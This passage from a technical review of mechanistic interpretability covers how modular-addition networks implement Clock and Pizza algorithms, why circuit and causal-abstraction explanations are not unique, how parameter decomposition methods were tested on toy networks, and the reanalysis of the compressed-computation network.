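A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

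cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on the sum a + b. Absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute, remove the ambiguity about which side of the centre it is on. The score for c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because opposite points on a circle always have the same midpoint, the centre, even when their sums differ. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different values of w, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

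"The Clock and the Pizza" tells the two algorithms apart by comparing how a small change to each input's embedding, its position in activation space, affects the score. The Pizza score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradient is the same for both inputs and their cosine similarity is 1. The Clock score's gradient is at angle w(c − b) for input a and w(c − a) for input b. The cosine similarity of these gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs of inputs.

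Averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c, the gradient similarity was 99.4% in a network with its attention held constant and 33.4% in a standard transformer. The second figure is well above zero, so the transformer follows the Clock formula only approximately, at least for small changes to the embeddings. A high similarity rules out the Clock but doesn't by itself establish the Pizza algorithm, because some networks whose embeddings don't form circles also have symmetric gradients.

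With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the first network's output scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, though it was the wrong algorithm for this network. A researcher who knew only the Clock could easily have mistaken it for an imperfect but basically correct account.

The task alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how far the attention pattern could depart from a constant one. As they raised this limit, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher limit.

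### Many explanations of one network

Clock and Pizza networks differ, so a further measurement can tell them apart. But a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. To count such explanations, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

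They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections, and ran each one with everything else removed. In the XOR network, 85 circuits gave the correct output on every input. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gates' values matched the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

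Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could serve as its variables. They tested each placement of variables in neurons with interchange interventions. An interchange intervention copies the chosen neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

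Some of these explanations differ only trivially. For another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some of them, the two neurons in the first layer compute NAND (not both inputs are 1) and NOR (neither is). NOR can't be 1 when NAND is 0, so a neuron that takes both as inputs receives only three of the four possible combinations. The gates "OR" and "copy the first input" give the same values on those three, so either label fits the neuron. Other differences are more serious. If we separate 0 from 1 at a different activation level, the first neuron computes NOR and the second NAND.

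As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger but also has far more tasks, and the results from these small networks aren't enough to tell which effect would be stronger.

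#### Choosing the smallest circuit

Choosing the simplest explanation that works may not be enough to identify the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuit containing only A gives the correct output on every input, and so does the circuit containing only B. Both circuits are as small as possible, so we can't choose between them by size.

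Interventions on single nodes distinguish the circuits. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0 because it has no node A to set. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both nodes always agrees with the network, and it is larger than either of the others.

VPD's any-subset requirement doesn't resolve this case. If A is marked important and B is not, the output stays correct whether B is on, off or partly on. The same is true if A and B are swapped, and marking both important incurs a larger penalty. A decomposition can therefore satisfy the requirement and still omit a backup that the network has.

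#### Evidence from language models

Researchers can't exhaustively search a whole language model in this way, but they can search parts of one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

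*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's depth and width that some with little overlap must produce almost the same output. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, a small difference in output doesn't change the prediction.

The choice between alternative circuits is fairly harmless if they all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters carry out the same function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analytic choices and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns circuits found from different inputs for the same task and the second concerns different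 ways of doing the analysis. A researcher usually has only one circuit, though, and can't tell from its score whether the alternatives would be interchangeable with it.

### When the map does the work

The XOR experiments matched an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. In larger networks a variable may be spread over a whole layer, so researchers apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the layer's activations. They swap some of the new coordinates between two runs and then map back to ordinary activations. If all the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

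Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which the map contributes a variable that the network lacks. The task has four inputs in two pairs, and the answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. A two-step algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then compares them. Another circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. It outputs D₂ and has no variable for whether the second pair matches.

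But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a map can compute B₂ by comparing them. For example, when both pairs match, D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and the map gives B₂ = 1. If we replace this value with B₂ = 0 from an input whose second pair differs, mapping back gives D₂ = 0, and the circuit outputs 0, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The circuit passes every such test, even though the comparison of D₁ and D₂ happens in the map.

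Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can be done very generally. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, for swaps that use values arising from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
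- Every output is possible from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, the map can assign every variable of the algorithm its correct value. A swap often creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can send each such combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. There are only countably many such combinations and uncountably many suitable activations, so each combination can have its own.

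The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information, ignoring rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it seems to hold in practice. When all five assumptions hold, a perfect IIA shows only that the algorithm and the network give the same answers.

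#### Trained and untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from linear ones to invertible neural networks with several layers. They began with a small network trained to compare two pairs. With linear maps, the match to the two-step algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the most complex maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed a difference that one might have taken as evidence about where the network computes the comparison. IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

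One algorithm, which copies the first input to a variable and computes everything else in a single step, had an IIA near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the trained maps were too small, since the network's activations did contain the information.

The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. The two smaller models never learned the task, but a complex map could still match them to the algorithm. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA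 from the start of training.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also show why an untrained language model is a useful control for an interpretability method. If the method finds the algorithm in the untrained model too, the score doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

### Simpler maps, new data and practical use

One response is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps tracked the model's own progress much better than more powerful maps did, matching the algorithm well only late in training, when the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. If a network stores a variable in a non-linear way, a linear map will miss it, but a more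 powerful map may supply a variable that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Earlier researchers had the same problem with probes. Some of them penalized a probe for its description length, but no rule for setting the size of the penalty won general acceptance.

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps between the two are allowed. In the network they discuss, which compares two pairs, matching variables to individual neurons failed, but rotating a layer's activations first was enough. As of 2025, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

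SAEs and parameter decomposition are already restricted in a similar way, since each SAE latent writes along one direction and each parameter subcomponent reads from one. This rules out the elaborate maps in the theorem, but it still allows absorption, where the right and wrong dictionaries are equally linear. It also allows the many interpretations of the XOR network, which required only a threshold on each neuron.

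Another reply is to test on new data. The map in the proof is extremely overfitted and is not guaranteed to work on inputs it was not built for. When Sutter and colleagues tested a language-model map on sentences whose names did not appear in its training data, IIA was low. But in their main experiments the maps generalised to held-out examples of the same kind, so the new data must differ in a way that matters for the algorithm. A network with two binary inputs leaves almost nothing to hold out, so one has to test new interventions instead.

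The last reply is to accept several descriptions and choose the one that suits the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Having more than one interpretation is unavoidable anyway. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that coarser levels of description give further interpretations.

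The description with the highest score may not be the best one. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly on every input but one. An algorithm with a special exception for that input matches the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm without the exception may still explain more, because it is simpler and lets us call the network's output on that input a mistake.

How much the choice between equally scoring explanations matters depends on what they are used for. In the network with two copies of its input, either node alone is enough to predict the output, but removing only one does not disable the behaviour. An SAE with absorption reconstructs activations as well as one without it, but its general latent, used as a detector, will miss the cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

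## Small trained networks whose mechanisms are known or thought to be known

If several explanations of a network can earn the same score, it helps to test decomposition methods on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Researchers usually choose a network small enough to inspect by hand, trained on a task simple enough to suggest what its weights should do, and measure how closely the learned parts match the expected ones. The first two versions of parameter decomposition, APD and SPD, were tested mainly on such networks, though the expected answer for one of those networks was probably wrong.

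### Scoring direction and size

The simplest test case is the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has one column for each feature. Braun and colleagues propose one mechanism per feature. The mechanism for feature j is a matrix Z⁽ʲ⁾ that keeps column j of W and has zeros everywhere else. These matrices sum to W, and each has rank one. When only feature j is active, replacing W with Z⁽ʲ⁾ has almost no effect on the output.

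Braun and colleagues are right to be cautious in calling these matrices "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth, because a column can affect the output even when its feature is absent. When two features that aren't neighbours are active together, the feature between them gets a false reading, and removing its column removes that reading too. The proposed ground truth is therefore correct only up to some interference.

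Two scores compare the learned components P₁, …, P_C with the columns of W. For each column j, one looks for the component whose own column j points most nearly in the same direction, and calls it c(j). The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of these best matches over the m features:

MMCS = (1/m) Σ_j max_c cos(P_{c,j}, W_j)

Here P_{c,j} is column j of component c. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares the lengths of the same pairs of columns:

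ML2R = (1/m) Σ_j ‖P_{c(j),j}‖ / ‖W_j‖

Perfect recovery gives 1 on both measures. A length ratio below 1 means the components are too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Because the ratio is an average, a value near 1 could also come from a mix of columns that are too long and too short.

Neither score depends on the other columns of the best-matching component. If P₁ is a copy of W and all other components are zero, then column j of P₁ equals column j of W for every j, so both scores are exactly 1. A lookup table can also score 1 on both, because its component for feature j needs only column j to be correct.

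One can detect both the copy and the lookup table by comparing whole matrices. If the columns of W have equal lengths, the cosine similarity between the copy and any one Z⁽ʲ⁾ is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with five features and 1/√40 ≈ 0.16 with forty, while a true component scores 1. Large numbers in the wrong columns also lower the similarity of a lookup table's components. One can also switch on the features one at a time and record which components are important. With the copy, it would be the same component every time.

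The copy is a risk mainly for APD, because SPD's subcomponents all have rank one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey ran SPD on the pentagon network with 20 subcomponents available. Plots of the largest ones show that five contain one column each and the rest are negligibly small, which also rules out the lookup table.

A high MMCS is also easy to get in two dimensions. Twenty random directions in a plane would give an MMCS of about 0.98 on average, because one of them nearly always lies close to any given column. In ten dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 100,000 has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a given column, so the network with 40 features in 10 dimensions is the harder test.

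### Recovery in the superposition networks

The table gives both scores for the two methods. The last two networks have an identity matrix between the step that compresses the features and the step that reads them back, and their scores cover only W.

| Network | APD: MMCS | APD: ML2R | SPD: MMCS | SPD: ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
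| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity added | Not recovered | Not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity added | Not recovered | Not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD finds the right directions to within about five degrees, but its columns are 7 to 11% too short. Since its components add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component learns small amounts of other mechanisms in order to reproduce interference, the slight noise that overlapping features add to the network's output. APD was also fragile on the pentagon network, where it worked only after they computed attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original. That change didn't help in other settings.

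SPD has almost no shrinkage and needed less tuning. The standard matrix factorisations, singular value decomposition and non-negative matrix factorisation, can't recover all the mechanisms because they return at most as many parts as the matrix's rank, which is 2 for the pentagon network and 10 for the larger one.

The identity matrix tests for endless splitting. SPD should find one subcomponent for each column of W and as many for the identity matrix as its rank. That makes 5 + 2 = 7 in the small network and 40 + 10 = 50 in the large one, and SPD found exactly these numbers. The extra subcomponents available to it stayed near zero.

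MMCS can't be used to score the pieces of the identity matrix itself, because no single set of pieces is the right one. The evidence is the number of pieces, their sum, and their importance on almost every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found these networks unmanageably difficult to decompose with APD.

### Fifty neurons for one hundred functions

The superposition networks store features and read them back. To test a network that also computes with its features, Braun and colleagues trained one with 50 neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 input features. The features take values between −1 and 1, and most are zero in any given input.

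A fixed random matrix gives each feature its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a residual connection adds the original activation to their output. The network then reads each output along its feature's direction.

The residual connection appears to supply the x, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x). An obvious solution is to give 50 of the features one neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature causes an error only when it is positive, which is half the time, and the average of x² is 1/3 in those cases. The expected squared error is therefore 1/6 for each ignored feature that is active, and 1/12, or about 0.083, averaged over all features.

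The trained network did better, at about 0.06, and didn't seem to favour any half of the features. It used several neurons for each feature and reused each neuron across several features. This looked like computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues more cautiously called it "compressed computation", because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

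A neuron's contribution to feature i is how strongly it reads feature i multiplied by how strongly it writes to output i. For every feature, APD found a component with nearly the same pattern of neuron contributions as the full network, apart from some shrinkage. Ablating half of the components at a time barely changed the output when the components for the active features were kept, but sharply raised the error when those components were ablated. Some components also partly computed the output for a second feature, and the error then depended on whether that feature was active.

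SPD also found 100 parts in the matrix that leads into the neurons. The dispute over the sum requirement concerns the matrix that leads out of them, which APD splits into about 100 parts and SPD keeps as a single block. Both papers nevertheless describe their result on this network as recovering ground truth up to a small error.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write that they were originally unsure which answer was right, and that SPD's decomposition clearly gives the single block. They also preferred this answer because SPD matched the network's contributions more closely than APD, its components didn't do part of a second feature's work, and the result fitted theoretical work that was then unpublished. These are reasonable grounds for believing SPD's answer, but researchers who use a decomposition to decide the ground truth can't also count its agreement with that ground truth as a test of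 the decomposition.

The agreement on the first matrix is weaker evidence than it looks. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so any matrix that reads from them, even one with random weights, can be written as 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to a single feature. Those pieces would match the network's contributions perfectly. Finding the directions without being given them is a useful result for SPD, but it could find the same 100 pieces in a network that computed something else.

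#### Setting the importance penalty

The decomposition SPD finds also depends on the weight of the importance penalty. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey varied this weight on the compressed computation network. At each setting they switched on one feature at a time, with a value of 0.75, and plotted the importance of every subcomponent.

When the penalty is too low, many subcomponents of the first matrix are important for the same feature. The output is still accurate, so this problem can't be detected from the reconstruction error. When the penalty is too high, the importances fall far below 1. The random masks then shrink subcomponents that the computation needs, and the reconstruction error rises. The block in the second matrix also splits into roughly one piece per feature, and many of these pieces are slightly important for other features.

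When the penalty is too high, SPD gives an answer much like APD's, and a researcher can tell from the reconstruction error that something is wrong. When the penalty is too low, the researcher has to notice that too many parts are important. That is easy only if they already expect one part per feature, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a language model.

### An unintended term in the labels

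Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, traced the network's good loss to its residual connection. Let G be the matrix of overlaps between the features' directions, so that G_ij is the dot product of directions i and j. When the network reads off what the residual connection delivers, it gets Gx instead of x. Since the target is x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

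ReLU(x) + (I − G)x = ReLU(x) + Mx

The directions have length 1, so the diagonal of M is zero. Its other entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. Suppose the directions of features 7 and 12 overlap by 0.04. If feature 7 is 1 and all others are 0, the residual connection adds 0.04 to output 12. The correct output there is 0, so the neurons must contribute −0.04. The neurons' training labels therefore mix different features, which Braun and colleagues hadn't intended.

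Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original set-up with an equivalent one, in which 50 neurons act directly on the 100 features and learn ReLU(x) + Mx. This simpler network reproduced the original results and let them change M without changing the ReLU task.

With the mixing matrix M set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the obvious solution that handles 50 features. If it had been computing 100 ReLU functions by sharing neurons, it should have kept its advantage over that solution. When M was filled with random numbers instead, the loss fell as their standard deviation σ rose from 0 to about 0.03, then increased as σ rose further to 0.08.

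Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helps training find a clever solution, which would then work without the mixing. They trained a network with mixing and then continued its training on clean labels. The loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.

#### How extra work can lower the loss

A rough calculation shows how an additional task can make the network's job easier. Suppose one feature is active at a time and the neurons' reading weights are never negative, which is nearly true of the trained network. For a positive input, the neurons then act as a linear map of rank at most 50, and the target is (I + M)x. For a negative input, the neurons output zero, and the target is Mx.

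Without mixing, the target for positive inputs is the identity, in which all 100 directions are equally strong. A map of rank 50 has to leave out half of them, and the loss is 1/12, as before. Adding a random M makes about half of the directions stronger and the rest weaker, so that the map can leave out the weak ones. For a symmetric random M, the loss for each active feature is then roughly

(1/6) × (0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)

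The middle term is the gain from leaving out weak directions, and the last is mostly the added loss from mixing that the neurons don't reproduce. The minimum loss is about 0.063, at σ ≈ 0.028, which is close to the original network's loss of about 0.06 and overlaps of about 0.03. The calculation also fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where I + M is strongest.

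The choice of 1,000 dimensions probably contributed to the mistake. Braun and colleagues chose that size because the trained network beat the obvious solution there, while smaller spaces gave worse results, so they happened to select a useful amount of mixing. In 200 dimensions the overlaps would be about 0.07, and by the formula above the trained network would have no advantage.

Bhagat and colleagues also explain why the network seemed to depend little on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so two different solutions looked like one that worked at every sparsity. When each feature is active on less than about 5% of inputs, training produces the solution that exploits mixing. Above about 20%, it produces one that serves 50 features and gives the others a constant offset.

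They have not fully reverse-engineered the network. A solution they built by factorising M beats the obvious one at some noise levels but doesn't reach the trained network's loss. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out that the noise sweep consists of single runs without error bars. The main result, that the advantage disappears on clean labels, is better supported because a later study repeated it with ten seeds.

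#### What happened to the ground truth

This changes the account of what the network's weights do, but not how closely the components match those weights. Braun and colleagues had inferred that the network computed 100 functions separately, based on its task, its good loss and the appearance of its weights. The decomposition methods seemed to confirm this hypothesis by returning 100 parts. But they returned those parts even though the hypothesis was probably false, so their success doesn't show that they can identify a network's mechanisms.

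The problem also affects the networks built to test whether a mechanism can span several layers. Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey added a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions. SPD again found one part per function in the matrices leading into the neurons, and in the two-layer network it found a single rank-50 block spanning both layers' output matrices. These networks have the same task, random directions and residual connection, so their labels contain the same mixing term. SPD may well have grouped weights across layers correctly, but we can no longer assume that the networks compute a separate ReLU for every feature.

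The pentagon network's ground truth is better supported. Replacing W with a single column hardly changes the output, which anyone can check by running the network. The proposed mechanism follows from a short calculation that uses the actual weights and doesn't rely on the network's loss.

### A network that does share its neurons

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, fixes the test case by removing the residual connection, so that M is zero and the target is exactly ReLU(x). Heimersheim also co-wrote the original paper and the one that refuted it. Each of the 100 features is active on 2% of inputs. The main version also feeds the features directly to the 50 neurons, without the random directions, because training with them gave the same solution.

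Even without the residual connection, the network trained on squared error handled only half of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore trained it on the average fourth power of the error (the L⁴ loss), which penalises large errors more heavily.

Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the two options are almost tied. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so by that measure the second option is clearly better.

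With the new loss, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean error. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have the same large error. It was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Across ten seeds, the ratio varied by at most 0.003.

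#### The binary code

An evenly spread error shows that the network shares its neurons among features, and the weights leading into the neurons show how. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that these weights fall into two clearly separate groups. Most are slightly negative, at about −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. The large weights give each feature a code, the set of neurons it switches on. Each code contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features.

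When a feature is positive, it raises the activations of its own neurons and slightly lowers all the others, which the ReLU sets to zero. When the feature is negative, its own neurons stay off and the output is close to zero, as the task requires. The output weights recover the feature from the pattern of active neurons. They are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing a linear map.

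Several checks support this account:

- Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produces on its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of another feature. For every pair of features with equally long codes, the largest output was then the second feature's. Which neurons are active therefore determines the answer, and their exact activations matter much less.
- They replaced the trained output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The loss rose to 1.15 times its original value.
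- They kept each feature's set of neurons and described everything else with three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output weights. The resulting network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one.
- They designed new codes by hand, with five neurons per feature and as little overlap between features as possible. The best of these had 1.12 times the trained network's loss.

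The obvious solution that handles 50 features has about 28 times the trained network's loss, and a random network has 56 times. Because the loss uses fourth powers of the errors, these ratios overstate the differences in error. A loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as large, and a loss 1.13 times as high corresponds to errors about 3% larger. The three-number description is still far closer to the trained network than the obvious solution is.

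Part of the network remains unexplained. The large input weights vary more than the three-number description allows, and making them equal increases the loss. About two thirds of this variation is associated with how many features a neuron serves, with smaller weights on neurons that serve more. But the weights vary almost as much in a designed code that uses every neuron equally often. The network's outputs are also too small, with a slope of about 0.81 where a true ReLU has 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference. Shrinking the active feature's output also reduces leakage into the outputs of features that share its neurons.

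Untrained random codes can overlap almost as little as trained ones, so small overlaps are not in themselves a sign of training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares trained networks of this type with random codes, using a measure of overlap on which 1 is the theoretical optimum. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the trained codes score 1.001 and the random ones 1.020. The trained codes allow more features to be active at once before identifying them becomes unreliable, about 4.5 against 3.1, but the ratio between these limits shrinks from 1.42 with 50 neurons to 1.18 with 400. The swap test and the weight replacement are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the regularity of the code.

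Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the dispute that more than one mechanism can produce a total loss that beats a baseline, and that telling them apart requires examining the errors on individual features, intervening on the network and explaining its weights. The repaired network has passed such checks, but nobody had run them on the original before it was first used as a test case. The repaired network's ground truth is still an approximate description of a trained network, and its discoverers included the word "likely" in their paper's title.

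### Tests on the repaired network and on a small transformer

The compressed computation network was meant as a test for parameter decomposition, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use the repaired version for this. No such decomposition appears to have been published by early December 2026. VPD, the newest of the three methods, also seems to lack a published test on any of these toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the earlier results as evidence that parameter decomposition can find known mechanisms, but their own experiments are on a language model, and VPD's loss differs from SPD's.

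Researchers can also choose a task and an architecture that seem to allow only one mechanism. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies a variant of SPD to a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers. In each training sequence, a marker token comes right before the token to remember and appears again at the end. To predict the remembered token, the model needs a two-step mechanism called an induction head, in which the first layer moves information from the marker to the token after it, and the second layer moves information from there to the final marker.

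The argument from the architecture is a better basis for ground truth than a low loss. It still needs to be checked against the trained weights, since even modular addition turned out to have more than one solution.

The same paper describes another way a decomposition can mislead. If the data use only a small part of a network, training can write a new, smaller circuit into the components the data leave unused. This circuit may need fewer parts than the original computation, but it doesn't explain the original network. This is a particular risk when researchers decompose a large model on a few sentences, as the paper does with GPT-2 on two sentences about athletes.

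For the repaired network, the matrix leading into the neurons would again be an easy test. Each of its weights belongs to a single feature, so a split into 100 columns is exact whatever the network computes. The result for the matrix leading out of the neurons is harder to predict. An active feature leaks into the outputs of other features that share its neurons, and switching off the weights for those outputs would remove the leak, slightly changing the network's output. Whether SPD or VPD returns 100 parts or a single block of rank 50 may depend on how much that change raises their losses.

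The reverse-engineering doesn't settle which of these answers would be correct. The output weights are close to a pseudoinverse, which is one linear map, but each of its rows serves one feature. Researchers would have to decide what counts as one mechanism before running the decomposition. Otherwise, they would again be taking the ground truth from the method under test.

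## Hand-built networks with planted circuits

The compressed computation network misled researchers because training set its weights, and the weights didn't compute what the task had led them to expect. An experimenter who writes the weights by hand knows the mechanism before running any method, and doesn't have to infer it from a good loss. The level of description is still partly a choice, since a pair of neurons that computes an absolute value could count as one mechanism or two. But a component of a decomposition that responds to something the network doesn't distinguish is wrong at every level.

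### A latent for one repeated input

Olah's hand-built network returns the absolute value of each entry of its input x, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each entry of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder recovers the planted neurons almost exactly, with one latent per neuron.

The extra latent for a repeated input, described earlier, appears when a single input p, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the data. This latent adds

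p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It reads along the direction of p, stays off unless the overlap exceeds a threshold, and writes p. The latents for the first three entries also rotate a little so that they no longer fire on p. The network itself has no neuron for p.

On p, the planted solution needs three active latents, while the memorised one produces the same output with only one. Memorisation therefore requires the transcoder's training data to repeat the input and the loss to penalise active latents. When Olah varied the number of repeats and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product, as expected if the benefit is the reduction in the sparsity penalty on each occurrence multiplied by the number of occurrences.

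To measure memorisation, Olah takes each latent's contribution to the output on p, written y_i(p), and compares its overlap with p as a whole to its largest overlap with a single entry:

m_i = ReLU( y_i(p)·p̂ − max_j y_i(p)·e_j )

Here p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and e_j is the direction of entry j, for j from 1 to 3. A planted latent for the first entry contributes (1, 0, 0). Its overlap with p̂ is 0.58 and its largest entry is 1, so its m_i is 0. A latent that has memorised p contributes (1, 1, 1), so its m_i is 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Summing m_i over all latents gives the transcoder's total memorisation. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing which input to suspect and what the correct latents are, so it suits planted cases better than language models.

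### Comparing how outputs change

The memorising latent gives the right output on p but the wrong outputs on nearby inputs. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and the first entry of p drops from 1 to 0.9. The network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), while the latent produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three entries at p, the network's Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the latent's is a matrix of ones.

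Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this equals 6, because each of the six wrong off-diagonal entries adds 1. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of compute. Multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results takes much less, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

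Comparing weights directly wouldn't work as well, because reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change what the layer computes. These changes don't affect the Jacobian of a ReLU layer either, because it depends only on the product of incoming and outgoing weights, summed over the active neurons.

With the extra penalty, the memorising latent disappeared from Olah's transcoder, though the latents for the three entries of p remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could still keep the memorised output and correct its Jacobian using latents that barely activate. For example, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has an activation of only 0.01 when x₁ is 1, so a penalty on the sum of activations barely affects it, but it contributes 1 to the Jacobian. Olah used a penalty closer to a count of active latents, which discourages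 this more strongly. He also suggests penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

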